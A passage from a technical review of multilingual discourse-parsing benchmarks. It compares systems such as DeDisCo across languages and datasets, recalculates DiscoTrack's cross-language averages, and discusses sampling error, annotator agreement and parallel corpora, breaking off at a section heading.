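The same organisers also report that the Korean corpus seems to merge different people or things into one entity, which their conversion doesn't correct. In the Hindi corpus, they often can't separate "part of" relations from coreference, so they treat both as coreference. CorPipe scores 7 points lower on Korean than on English GUM, and some of that difference may not be due to the Korean language.

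## Trained discourse relation classifiers across languages

Classifiers trained on the DISRPT datasets vary widely in accuracy, both between languages and within English. DeDisCo, which won the 2025 competition, chose the annotators' label for 97.1% of the Thai test relations but 50.1% of the Basque ones. Its scores on the 14 English datasets ranged from 54.3% to 90.0%. The amount of training data explains only a small part of this variation, and much of the rest seems to come from the texts and their annotations.

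### One model for all datasets

In earlier editions, the best teams trained separate models for individual datasets or groups of datasets. For 2025, Braud and colleagues allowed each team one model per task, with at most 4 billion parameters. A team could combine several smaller models if their total parameter count stayed under the limit. The cap allowed the organisers to rerun every entry, but a larger trained model could score higher.

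Training one model on all the datasets together seems to work better than training a separate model on each. Pujol, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *DisCuT and DiscReT*, tried both approaches with a small multilingual model. Average accuracy on the development data, which teams use to compare versions of their systems, was 55.2% with separate training and 62.5% with joint training. Accuracy was only 57.0% when they trained the model on one group of languages after another, apparently because it forgot what it had learned from the earlier groups.

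### How DeDisCo works

In *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-4B, an open language model that supports over 100 languages. It has 4.02 billion parameters, slightly more than the shared task allowed, so they removed the layer that changed its input least. After training, the pruned model performed about as well as the full one.

DeDisCo reads a long English prompt and writes one of the 17 labels. For "The door would not open because the lock had rusted", the prompt would contain:

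- the language, corpus and annotation framework
- the two units, "The door would not open" and "because the lock had rusted"
- the direction of the relation, here from the second unit to the first
- the context, meaning the sentence or sentences containing the units and one sentence on either side
- whether the same person produced both units, how far apart they are and where they stand in the document

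Human annotators chose the two units and supplied the direction. A program analysing a new document would have to work out both, so it would probably make more mistakes than DeDisCo's accuracy suggests.

Ju and colleagues retrained the system several times, leaving out one kind of information each time. The table shows each version's average accuracy and its accuracy in three languages.

| Left out | All datasets | Thai | Nigerian Pidgin | Polish |
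|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3 | 96.7 | 59.4 | 74.0 |
| Direction | 63.8 | 96.6 | 51.1 | 63.0 |
| Context | 66.6 | 96.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Language, corpus and framework | 70.1 | 96.9 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| Speaker, distance and position | 71.2 | 96.5 | 61.2 | 73.6 |
| Translated training data | 70.8 | 96.5 | 60.2 | 72.1 |

Direction matters most on average, and context matters most in Polish and Nigerian Pidgin. Naming the language, corpus and framework adds only about 1 point on average, but 7 points on the German RST corpus.

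### Translated training data

To help languages with little data and low scores, Ju and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate English training examples into Czech, Dutch, French, Basque, German and Persian. They chose English texts of a similar kind, matched the mix of labels and added about 75% as much data as each corpus already had. They left out examples that broke a corpus's annotation rules. For instance, German RST annotators don't treat relative clauses as separate units, so the German additions contained none.

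| Corpus | Without translations | With translations | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 52.2 | 54.6 | +12 of 485 |
| German RST | 64.1 | 67.0 | +8 of 273 |
| French | 58.9 | 60.4 | +9 of 621 |
| Dutch | 67.7 | 68.6 | +3 of 325 |
| Persian | 59.6 | 60.5 | +5 of 592 |
| German PDTB | 69.1 | 67.0 | −4 of 194 |
| Czech | 57.4 | 52.7 | −7 of 148 |

These changes are too small to show which languages benefited from translation, because scores differ about as much between runs. When the organisers reproduced DeDisCo, it scored 50.1% on Basque, with 22 fewer correct answers than in the team's own run, while its Czech score rose from 52.7% to 56.1%.

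Accuracy also rose on all five English datasets that supplied the examples, by 1.9 points on average, although the originals were already in the training data. Accuracy on the seven target datasets rose by only 0.3 points on average. If these figures are more than noise, the translations slightly widened the gap between the English and target datasets, although they might have been expected to narrow it.

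### Accuracy by dataset

The next table gives DeDisCo's accuracy as reproduced by the organisers. The average over all 38 datasets is 71.2%. "Dependency" stands for discourse dependency corpora. A zero in the training column marks a dataset that the organisers used only for testing.

| Dataset | Framework | Kind of text | Training relations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai TDTB | PDTB | News | 8,274 | 97.1 |
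| **English MSDC** | SDRT | Minecraft dialogue | 19,598 | 90.0 |
| Chinese CDTB | PDTB | News | 3,657 | 90.0 |
| **English SciDTB** | Dependency | Scientific abstracts | 6,060 | 84.3 |
| **English PDTB** | PDTB | News | 39,524 | 83.5 |
| Spanish SCTB | RST | Mixed | 439 | 80.5 |
| Portuguese CRPC | PDTB | News, fiction, teaching texts | 8,794 | 78.6 |
| **English STAC** | SDRT | Dialogue | 9,912 | 77.0 |
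| **English GUM** | Enhanced RST | Mixed | 23,465 | 76.5 |
| Chinese TED | PDTB | Talks | 10,649 | 75.6 |
| Chinese SCTB | RST | Mixed | 439 | 75.5 |
| Chinese SciDTB | Dependency | Scientific abstracts | 801 | 75.4 |
| Chinese GCDT | RST | Mixed | 6,454 | 75.1 |
| Russian RRT | RST | Blogs and news | 20,014 | 73.9 |
| **English GUM** | PDTB | Mixed | 10,519 | 73.5 |
| **English RST-DT** | RST | News | 16,002 | 73.1 |
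| Polish PDC | ISO | Mixed | 7,040 | 72.0 |
| Italian LUNA | PDTB | Conversation | 944 | 72.0 |
| **English CovDTB** | Dependency | COVID-19 abstracts | 0 | 71.5 |
| Portuguese CSTN | RST | News | 4,148 | 71.3 |
| Portuguese TED | PDTB | Talks | 0 | 70.3 |
| Spanish RST-STB | RST | Mixed | 2,240 | 69.3 |
| **English TED** | PDTB | Talks | 0 | 69.0 |
| Turkish TDB | PDTB | Mixed | 2,444 | 68.7 |
| **English GENTLE** | Enhanced RST | Unusual genres | 0 | 68.3 |
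| German PCC | PDTB | Newspaper commentary | 1,723 | 67.5 |
| Dutch NLDT | RST | Expository and persuasive | 1,608 | 67.4 |
| **English GENTLE** | PDTB | Unusual genres | 0 | 67.3 |
| **English UMUC** | RST | Diplomatic speeches | 3,988 | 65.9 |
| German PCC | RST | Newspaper commentary | 2,349 | 64.1 |
| **English OLL** | RST | Online class discussion | 2,217 | 62.7 |
| French ANNODIS | SDRT | News and Wikipedia | 2,177 | 60.1 |
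| Nigerian Pidgin DiscoNaija | PDTB | Speech | 7,834 | 59.9 |
| Persian PRSTC | RST | News | 4,100 | 59.3 |
| Turkish TED | PDTB | Talks | 0 | 58.7 |
| Czech CRDT | RST | News | 978 | 56.1 |
| **English STS** | RST | Scholarly debate | 2,446 | 54.3 |
| Basque ERT | RST | Medical and scientific | 2,533 | 50.1 |

### Where the systems disagree

The other four entries averaged between 60.1% and 67.8%. The runner-up was HITS, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. In *HITS at DISRPT 2025*, Fan, Banerjee and Strube (2025) had a much larger model explain the correct answers to the training examples that HITS had got wrong, then trained HITS on those explanations.

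DiscReT (Pujol and colleagues) and CLaC (Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim, 2025, *CLaC at DISRPT 2025*) both use the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. SeCoRel uses the smaller base version. The table compares all five systems on languages with a single relation dataset.

| Language | DeDisCo | HITS | DiscReT | CLaC | SeCoRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 97.1 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
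| Polish | 72.0 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 54.8 | 52.8 |
| Italian | 72.0 | 68.5 | 66.7 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| French | 60.1 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 59.9 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| Persian | 59.3 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| Czech | 56.1 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Basque | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 50.9 | 52.6 |

DeDisCo scores 12 points higher in Polish than in Nigerian Pidgin, while CLaC and SeCoRel score slightly lower in Polish. Context probably explains much of this difference between systems. DeDisCo and HITS, which use the sentences around the two discourse units, both score 72.0% in Polish, while DiscReT and CLaC are given only the units. Without context, DeDisCo's Polish score falls to about CLaC's level.

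Four of the five systems score lowest on Czech, while DeDisCo scores lowest on Basque. DeDisCo's Basque score is the lowest of the five in the organisers' reproduction, but the 54.6% from its own team's run would have been the highest. It is therefore uncertain which of the two languages is harder.

### Testing the explanations

DeDisCo tends to be more accurate on datasets with more training data, but the relationship is weak. Across the 32 datasets with training data, the correlation between its accuracy and the logarithm of the number of training relations is about 0.36, so data size accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation. Italian and Czech have almost the same number of training relations, 944 and 978, yet their scores differ by 16 points. The Spanish and Chinese SCTB corpora do well with only 439 relations each, perhaps because the model also learned from larger corpora in the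 same languages.

Braud and colleagues attribute the low score on Nigerian Pidgin to a lack of text in the underlying model's original training data, but this can't explain most of the other low scores. DeDisCo scores no better on French, which has a huge amount of text online, than on Pidgin, and it scores even lower on the English STS corpus.

Pujol and colleagues' results also suggest that differences in annotation affect accuracy. They trained one model on the datasets the organisers released early, then another on the full collection. On the development data, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 54.9% in Nigerian Pidgin and from 38.4% to 58.6% in Polish, a language with far more text online. On the German PDTB corpus, it rose from 32.3% to 57.8%. The first model scored 55.0% on the same German newspaper commentaries with RST annotations, so its low PDTB score is unlikely to be due to a poor grasp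 of German.

The choice of framework seems to matter less once a system has trained on examples of it. Li and Carenini report average scores for DeDisCo ranging from 64.9% on RST corpora to 83.0% on SDRT corpora, but these corpora contain different texts. Where two frameworks cover the same texts, its scores differ by only 3.0 points on GUM, 1.0 on GENTLE and 3.4 on the German commentaries. Within SDRT, by contrast, scores range from 60.1% on French news and Wikipedia articles to 90.0% on English conversations between Minecraft players. Those conversations contain about 231,000 words but only about 2,600 distinct ones, and their annotators used only ten of the labels.

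GENTLE measures the effect of genre more cleanly, since its poetry, legal writing and other unusual texts follow the same annotation schemes as GUM. Although both corpora are in English, DeDisCo scores 8 points lower on GENTLE than on GUM with Enhanced RST labels and 6 points lower with PDTB labels.

Very long units may explain the low score on STS, where Braud and colleagues found some units of more than 2,000 words. Average length doesn't explain it, because units average about 22 words in both STS and the Spanish SCTB, and DeDisCo scores 80.5% on the Spanish corpus. Basque and Czech units average only 10 or 11 words, so length can't explain the low scores there. Researchers could test the explanation for STS by comparing accuracy on its longest and shortest units.

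### Thai and Nigerian Pidgin

The Thai and Nigerian Pidgin corpora both follow the PDTB framework and have similar amounts of training data (8,274 and 7,834 relations) and numbers of labels (12 and 13). Yet all five systems score 35 to 41 points higher in Thai.

Li and Carenini attribute the contrast to connectives, and the published counts support this explanation. The Thai test set has 1,344 relations and 1,344 connectives, so practically every relation is explicit. The Pidgin test set has 1,017 relations but only 388 connectives. A Thai classifier can do well by learning which relation each connective usually signals, whereas a Pidgin classifier often has to infer the relation from the meaning of the two units.

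Removing the surrounding sentences or the direction hardly changes DeDisCo's Thai accuracy, as one would expect if the connective nearly gives away the answer. In Pidgin, removing the surrounding sentences lowers its accuracy by 16 points. But DiscReT scores 57.7% in Pidgin without them, so this drop may partly reflect how DeDisCo works.

These systems can also process Pidgin to some extent. In the organisers' results, Pujol and colleagues' system has an F1 of 80.7% in Pidgin and 90.8% in Thai on the separate task of finding connectives. This 10-point gap is much smaller than the gap in classifying relations, and the system scores higher in Pidgin than in Polish or Italian.

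In *Implicit Discourse Relation Classification For Nigerian Pidgin*, Saeed, Bourgonje and Demberg (2024) studied implicit relations in an early version of the same corpus. They first tested a classifier trained on English news. It worked better on the original Pidgin than on a machine translation into English, which suggests that translation errors hurt performance more than the unfamiliar language did.

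The most successful method was to translate the English PDTB into Pidgin and train the English classifier further on the result. With 11 relation types, this raised F1 by about a third over the English classifier alone. Translation helped DeDisCo less clearly, probably because DeDisCo already had real examples in each language. Even so, Saeed and colleagues' best accuracy was 44.0% with 11 types and 63.1% with four broad ones. The training text was financial news, while the 601 test relations came from radio programmes and life stories.

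These results give a rough idea of how much connectives might matter. About 38% of the relations in the DISRPT test set for Pidgin have a connective. If DeDisCo classified 44% of the others correctly, it would need about 86% on those with a connective to reach its overall score:

$$0.38 \times 86\% + 0.62 \times 44\% \approx 60\%$$

A classifier would then score about 86% on a Pidgin corpus containing only relations with connectives, which would close about 26 points of the 37-point gap between Pidgin and Thai. This estimate is only illustrative because the labels and systems differ. Separate published scores for explicit and implicit relations would allow the effect to be measured.

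Connectives don't explain the differences among the other corpora nearly as well. The table includes the Polish corpus because its annotators also marked connectives.

| Corpus | Connectives per 100 relations | Labels | DeDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai TDTB | 100 | 12 | 97.1 |
| Italian LUNA | 70 | 11 | 72.0 |
| Polish PDC | 60 | 12 | 72.0 |
| English PDTB | 55 | 13 | 83.5 |
| Portuguese CRPC | 46 | 12 | 78.6 |
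| Nigerian Pidgin DiscoNaija | 41 | 13 | 59.9 |
| Chinese CDTB | 31 | 9 | 90.0 |

The Chinese corpus has the fewest connectives and the second-highest score, perhaps helped by its small set of labels. The kind of text may also partly explain the contrast between Thai and Pidgin, since the Thai corpus is written news and the Pidgin corpus is transcribed speech.

### What training adds

Turk and colleagues compared their trained system with Claude Opus 4.0, a 2025 Anthropic model that they prompted but did not train. On development data, the trained system averaged 67.5% and Claude 40.9%. The trained system scored 95.9% in Thai and 53.3% in Nigerian Pidgin, while Claude scored 64.3% and 28.2%. Both did much better in Thai, so the difference between the two languages doesn't depend on how the model learned the task.

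Results on GENTLE show more directly what a system can learn from annotated examples. DeDisCo scored 43 points higher than the prompted GPT-5-mini on the Enhanced RST version and 20 points higher on the PDTB version. Li and Carenini based their prompt closely on DeDisCo's, so the two models received much the same information about each relation. DeDisCo hadn't trained on GENTLE either, but it had trained on thousands of examples from GUM in each framework. It apparently learned from them how Enhanced RST annotators use their labels, which GPT-5-mini had to guess.

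DeDisCo's scores measure how well a small model can learn the annotators' choices from the available examples, which the flat scores of prompted models don't measure. Another few thousand annotated Czech relations would probably raise DeDisCo's Czech score without changing what Claude or GPT-5-mini can do unaided, so its low score in Czech is weak evidence that a general model understands the language poorly.

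## How averaging, sample size and human baselines affect the gap

DeDisCo's English gap ranges from 2 to 10 points, depending on how one averages its scores on the 38 DISRPT datasets. In DiscoTrack, mistakes in the published averages reverse the sign of several gaps. Many of the remaining differences could be due to chance. Neither DiscoTrack nor BeDiscovER has human scores in any language but English, so we cannot tell which languages' questions are simply harder.

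### Three ways to average

A gap needs a single score for all the languages other than English. There are three common ways to get one:

- pool all the questions and count the share of right answers
- average the scores of the datasets
- average the datasets within each language, then average the languages

Suppose dataset *d* has *n* questions and a model answers a share *a* of them correctly. With *D* datasets in *L* languages, the three scores are:

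$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_d n_d a_d}{\sum_d n_d} \qquad \text{by dataset} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d a_d \qquad \text{by language} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{D_l}\sum_{d \in l} a_d$$

GPT-4o mini's zero-shot scores on ENTMAX, the task of naming the most-mentioned entity, show how much the choice can matter. The counts of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Language | Correct | Questions | Score (%) |
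|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52 | 221 | 23.5 |
| Polish | 146 | 500 | 29.2 |
| Turkish | 4 | 22 | 18.2 |
| Czech | 317 | 500 | 63.4 |
| French | 49 | 143 | 34.3 |
| Russian | 101 | 179 | 56.4 |
| Spanish | 266 | 500 | 53.2 |
| Total | 935 | 2,065 | |

GPT-4o mini answers 935 of the 2,065 pooled questions correctly, or 45.3%, while the average of its seven language scores is 39.7%. It scores 31.6% in English, so the gap is −13.7 points with pooling and −8.1 with averaging. Czech and Spanish, where the model does well, supply almost half of the pooled questions. In the average by language, each Turkish question counts as much as 23 Czech ones.

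DISRPT has several datasets in some languages, so all three methods give different results on it. The table shows averages for DeDisCo, recalculated from the accuracies and test-set sizes that Braud and colleagues published. The last row combines two of the methods. Gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Method | English | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all relations | 22,054/28,116 = 78.4 | 11,417/15,600 = 73.2 | 5.3 |
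| Average datasets | 1,016.9/14 = 72.6 | 1,688.4/24 = 70.3 | 2.3 |
| Average datasets within each language, then languages | 72.6 | 1,023.9/15 = 68.3 | 4.4 |
| Pool relations within each language, then average languages | 78.4 | 1,024.3/15 = 68.3 | 10.2 |

The gap of about 10 points in Li and Carenini's scores by language comes from the method in the last row. That method produces the largest gap of the four because it pools the English datasets but averages scores across the other languages. The biggest datasets therefore dominate the English score, while small languages such as Czech and Basque, where DeDisCo does badly, count as much as Chinese.

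A single dataset can change these figures substantially. The Minecraft conversations supply 21% of the English test relations, and DeDisCo classifies 90% of those correctly. Without them, the pooled English score falls to 75.3% and the largest gap shrinks from 10.2 points to 7.0. Leaving out Thai instead would widen the gap to 12.2 points.

The averaging method matters much less when no dataset dominates. CorPipe, the winner of the 2026 coreference competition, averages 81.3 on its three English datasets. On the datasets in other languages, it averages 76.6 if each dataset counts equally and 76.5 if each language does, so the gap is 4.7 or 4.8 points.

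The right average depends on the question. A pooled score estimates how often a system is right on an item drawn at random from the benchmark, but the mix of items mostly reflects which projects had the resources to annotate a lot of text. An average of the per-language scores is better for estimating how a system does in a typical language, though it covers only languages that have corpora and gives Basque as much weight as Chinese.

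### Errors in DiscoTrack's averages

The non-English figures in Bu and colleagues' table of scores by task are averages of the scores for each language, although the table is labelled "Micro scores", the usual name for pooled scores. For GPT-4o mini on ENTMAX, for example, the table gives the average by language, 39.7, rather than the pooled score, 45.3.

Some of these averages don't match the scores by language in the paper's appendix:

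| Model and task | English | Published non-English | Recalculated non-English | Published gap | Recalculated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, zero-shot, ENTMAX | 37.2 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 3.1 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot, connective detection | 47.2 | 48.8 | 39.6 | −1.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, few-shot, connective detection | 52.7 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot, relation classification | 33.4 | 27.5 | 24.9 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

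The GPT-5 error apparently comes from leaving Spanish out of the sum but still dividing by seven languages. The scores in German, Polish, Turkish, Czech, French and Russian add up to 238.4, which gives 34.1 when divided by seven. With Spanish, the sum is 295.6 and the average is 42.2. The other errors have no such obvious explanation.

A second table in the paper combines the six multilingual tasks into one English and one non-English score for each model. In that table, GPT-5 without examples is the only model that does worse in English, with 33.2 against 34.3. Averaging its six English task scores gives a different figure:

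$$\frac{37.2 + 10.4 + 72.0 + 45.8 + 47.0 + 21.2}{6} = 38.9$$

The same calculation for the other languages gives 34.4, close to the published figure. GPT-5 therefore leads in English by 4.5 points instead of trailing by 1.0.

| Model | Published English / other | Published gap | Recalculated English / other | Recalculated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 36.6 / 34.1 | 2.5 | 36.6 / 32.4 | 4.2 |
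| GPT-4o mini, few-shot | 41.1 / 36.5 | 4.7 | 41.1 / 34.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 33.2 / 34.3 | −1.0 | 38.9 / 34.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, few-shot | 38.5 / 36.8 | 1.6 | 38.6 / 36.8 | 1.8 |

The error also makes GPT-5 look weaker in English than GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model. Another mistake in the same row adds to this impression by giving GPT-5's average on the English-only tasks as 41.2, when its scores on them average 45.2. The 41.2 is probably a typo, because the published average for all tasks, 40.2, is the mean of 45.2 and GPT-5's published overall multilingual score, 35.2.

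These recalculations correct only the arithmetic, and some of the underlying scores are also doubtful. Leaving out the French coreference questions, whose answer key may be faulty, cuts GPT-5's zero-shot gap from 4.5 points to 3.4. Faults in coreference corpora can also affect the gap. When the 2026 competition's organisers reran their baseline on a repaired Latin corpus, its average gap with English narrowed by 1.3 points.

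### Different languages in different tasks

DiscoTrack's combined non-English score also weights languages unevenly. Each task counts for a sixth of the score, and the languages in a task share that sixth equally. German, Polish and Turkish appear in all six tasks, so each has a weight of 13.5%. Italian and Thai appear only in relation classification and connective detection, so each has a weight of 3.6%, and even a large improvement in Thai would barely raise a model's combined score.

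Uneven task coverage can create a gap even if a model is equally able in every language. The English score covers all six tasks, but Spanish, for example, contributes only to relation classification and the three entity tasks. If the Spanish corpus is easy, it raises the entity scores but doesn't affect connective detection. The combined figure therefore depends on which corpora were available for each task.

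GPT-5's zero-shot gap is 4.5 points with all six tasks, 2.9 without the coreference judgements and about 6.5 without ENTMAX. Restricting the comparison to German, Polish and Turkish makes the language sets equal and gives a gap of 3.2 points. But GPT-5's average scores in those languages differ greatly, at 42.0 in German, 34.1 in Polish and 30.9 in Turkish. It does better in German than in English by this measure, partly because the German counting questions are easy to guess.

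Averaging across tasks also combines points that aren't equivalent. A model that moves from guessing to perfect answers gains about 50 points on the coreference judgements and 94 on relation classification, so equal improvements in skill don't raise the combined score equally.

### How much could be chance

A model's score would change somewhat if the benchmark had different questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. Over many repeated tests, 95% of such intervals would contain the score that the model would get with an unlimited supply of questions. For a share *p* of right answers to *n* questions, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

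$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

GPT-5 without examples got 5 of the 22 Turkish ENTMAX questions right, or 22.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 43%, so GPT-5 could be much worse in Turkish than in English or slightly better. With 250 right answers out of 500, the interval is narrower, from 45.6% to 54.4%.

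Bu and colleagues don't give intervals for their scores. Here they are for GPT-5's zero-shot scores on ENTMAX:

| Language | Questions | Score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 234 | 37.2 | 31–44 |
| German | 221 | 26.2 | 21–32 |
| Polish | 500 | 28.2 | 24–32 |
| Turkish | 22 | 22.7 | 10–43 |
| Czech | 500 | 70.4 | 66–74 |
| French | 143 | 32.2 | 25–40 |
| Russian | 179 | 58.7 | 51–66 |
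| Spanish | 500 | 57.2 | 53–61 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the high scores in Czech, Russian and Spanish, or the lower ones in German and Polish. The French and Turkish scores are too uncertain to place above or below English.

The 22 Turkish questions also make the average by language much less certain. They are only 1% of the questions but account for about 60% of the sampling variance in GPT-5's non-English average. Averaging by language gives a gap of −5.0 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap could be zero. Pooling the same answers gives a non-English score of 48.1% and a gap of −10.9 points, with a margin of about 6.5, which is a clear English disadvantage.

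Even with 500 questions per language, if a model gets about half the answers right, its scores in two languages have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-5's zero-shot scores on relation classification are within 6 points of its English score in eight of the 11 other languages. The exceptions, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, are all higher than English. Even the Italian difference of 7.2 points could be due to chance, because making 11 comparisons increases the probability that at least one will show a large difference by chance.

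An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points requires about 1,570 questions in each language, while a gap of 10 points requires about 390. DiscoTrack's largest test sets can therefore detect large differences between languages but will often miss the small ones that appear in its averages.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but many of the questions aren't. DiscoTrack has 376 Turkish counting questions, but its Turkish corpus has only 24 documents, or about 16 questions per document. A model that confuses two characters in a story may get several questions about that story wrong. If answers about the same document had a correlation of just 0.1, the 376 questions would carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

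Scores also vary between runs of the same system. When the DISRPT organisers reran one team's segmentation system, its average score across all datasets rose by 1.4 points. Braud and colleagues wanted to test this variation more thoroughly but lacked the time and computing power for repeated runs.

### The choice of corpora

More questions from the same corpora would reduce sampling error but wouldn't show how the results would differ with other corpora. The uncertainty from the choice of corpora is probably larger than the sampling error. DeDisCo's accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.3 points across the English datasets and 10.5 points across the others, while the two averages differ by only 2.3 points.

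If the datasets were random samples of all possible corpora, the standard error of the gap would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{9.3^2}{14} + \frac{10.5^2}{24}} \approx 3.3$$

The 95% interval for the gap would then run from about −4 to 9 points. With a different set of corpora, DeDisCo could plausibly have scored higher in other languages than in English. The real uncertainty may be greater, because some datasets, such as the two versions of GUM, share texts.

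The organisers of the coreference competition faced a similar problem and dropped two small corpora, one English and one German, because their scores were unstable. According to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, each has only 19 documents and fewer than 11,000 words. Leaving them out makes the ranking of systems more stable, but the average then covers fewer kinds of text. Keeping the small corpora and reporting their wide intervals would avoid that loss.

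### Human scores in English only

A gap might also arise because the questions are harder in one language for everyone. To check this, researchers need people to answer the same questions. Bu and colleagues asked two annotators to solve 30 randomly chosen examples of each English task and tested the models on the same examples. The annotators did better than every model on every task, and their lowest scores were on supplying implicit connectives. Even with examples in its prompt, GPT-5 scored only about half as high as the annotators on detecting bridging and on finding what a bridging expression depends on.

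A person who gets 24 of 30 questions right scores 80%, with an interval from 63% to 90%. People came first on all 11 tasks, which is stronger evidence than the result on any one of them. Some of their lead may come from knowing the rules. For ENTMAX, the annotators followed guidelines on which answers are acceptable, and the published prompt leaves those guidelines out.

The human scores say nothing about the other 11 languages, where they would matter most for interpreting a gap. Suppose a model scores 75% on English coreference and 65% on Turkish, and people score 90% in English. If people score 80% in Turkish, the Turkish questions are harder for them by the same 10 points, and the model has no particular weakness in Turkish. If people score 95% in Turkish, the model's weakness is larger than the gap suggests. Subtracting the human gap from the model's gap separates the two cases:

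$$\text{excess gap} = (M_{\text{English}} - M_{\text{Turkish}}) - (H_{\text{English}} - H_{\text{Turkish}})$$

*M* stands for the model's scores and *H* for the human scores. The excess gap is 0 in the first case and 15 points in the second. Without a Turkish human score, both cases are possible.

Using experienced annotators in one language and untrained volunteers in another would introduce a new mismatch into the human scores. Bilingual annotators who answer questions in both languages would reduce it, provided they read both equally well. Estimating a human score of 80% to within 5 points would take about 250 questions, more than eight times as many as Bu and colleagues used for each task.

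### Annotator agreement as a substitute

BeDiscovER has no human scores, so Li and Carenini use the agreement between the corpora's original annotators instead. The table gives this agreement as kappa values, with a range where Li and Carenini found more than one figure.

| Language | Kappa by corpus |
|---|---|
| English | UN speeches 0.31; STAC 0.58; RST Discourse Treebank 0.62–0.82; TED talks 0.92 |
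| Czech | CRDT 0.41–0.66 |
| Basque | ERT 0.56 |
| French | ANNODIS 0.57 |
| Chinese | GCDT 0.57; SciDTB 0.72; CDTB 0.94 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | DiscoNaija 0.60–0.94 |
| Portuguese | CSTN 0.66; TED talks 0.76; CRPC 0.71–0.88 |
| Dutch | NLDT 0.70 |
| Turkish | TED talks 0.71; TDB 0.73–0.94 |
| German | PCC with PDTB labels 0.74; with RST labels 0.74–0.91 |
| Spanish | RST-STB 0.78; SCTB 0.64–1.0 |
| Russian | RRT 0.80 |
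| Thai | TDTB 0.84 |

Agreement ranges from 0.57 to 0.94 across the Chinese corpora, so it varies too much within a language to measure how hard that language is. Even in the TED talks, which come from a single project that used one framework, kappa is 0.92 in English but 0.76 in Portuguese and 0.71 in Turkish. Either the relations were harder to judge in those two languages or the annotation teams worked less consistently.

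Annotator agreement seems to affect the scores somewhat. Across the 30 datasets with an agreement figure, using the midpoint of each range, agreement has a correlation of about 0.4 with DeDisCo's accuracy. This is expected, since inconsistent labels are harder to learn and predict. However, agreement accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in accuracy, and texts that are hard for people may also be hard for a model for reasons other than inconsistent labels.

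Kappa can't stand in for a human score on the same scale as accuracy. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

The Basque value of 0.56 would correspond to agreement on 63% of relations if chance agreement were 15%, and on 74% if it were 40%. Chance agreement depends on the number of labels and how common each one is, and these differ between corpora.

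Even the raw percentage of agreement between annotators would understate human accuracy. Suppose two annotators each choose the corpus's final label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of the relations, and they make the same mistake on at most 4%, so they agree on no more than 68%. A model with 75% accuracy would score above that agreement rate but still be less accurate than either annotator.

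This may have happened with the UN speeches, where DeDisCo's accuracy is 65.9%. Unless chance agreement was above 50%, DeDisCo matched the final labels more often than the annotators matched each other. That would not show that it understands the speeches better than they did, because it had trained on nearly 4,000 of those labels, while the annotators had to work out the relations themselves.

Li and Carenini acknowledge that annotator agreement is an imperfect substitute for a human baseline, partly because the annotators had different instructions from the models. They still conclude from the mostly high kappa values that language models have a lot of room for improvement. This conclusion is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole, because prompted models score below 50% on many corpora with high agreement, but it doesn't support a comparison between languages.

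### What a results table should contain

Most of these problems would be visible, and some would disappear, if researchers published more than percentages. For each language and task, a results table should give:

- the number of right answers and the number of questions, so that readers can check the percentages and calculate other averages
- the number of documents, with a confidence interval that allows for several questions about the same document
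- the score of a program that always gives the most common answer
- the spread over repeated runs
- the score of people who read the language well, on the same questions and with the same instructions as the model

A table that reports an average across languages should list the languages, state the averaging method and treat English like the other languages. An average across tasks should use only languages that appear in all of them. In DiscoTrack, those languages are English, German, Polish and Turkish, and the Turkish figure would still depend partly on 22 questions.

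## Comparisons that hold the content constant across languages

When every language has its own texts, no method of averaging can fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the texts. Testing a system on the same content in each language separates them better. The few such comparisons for discourse are small. In the most useful one, five trained systems scored at least as high in Portuguese as in English and between 1 and 10 points lower in Turkish. Comparisons of prompted models cover many more languages, but they test only related skills, such as reading comprehension.

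### What parallel texts control

Parallel texts are versions of one text in several languages, usually an original and its translations. They have the same topic, genre, people and order of events. If a system does worse on the Turkish version of a talk than on the English one, a harder subject can't be the reason.

Translated text still differs from text originally written in the same language. Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn (2015), in *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese*, confirmed that programs can tell the two apart, using material that included parliamentary debates, literature and TED talks. A system that performs well on translated Turkish might therefore do better or worse on a novel originally written in Turkish.

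Translators add and drop connectives. If a translator splits "The door would not open because the lock had rusted" into two sentences and leaves out "because", the relation becomes implicit and harder to classify, although the content is the same. Different people also annotate each version, so differences in their annotation habits can still produce a gap between languages.

### The TED Multilingual Discourse Bank

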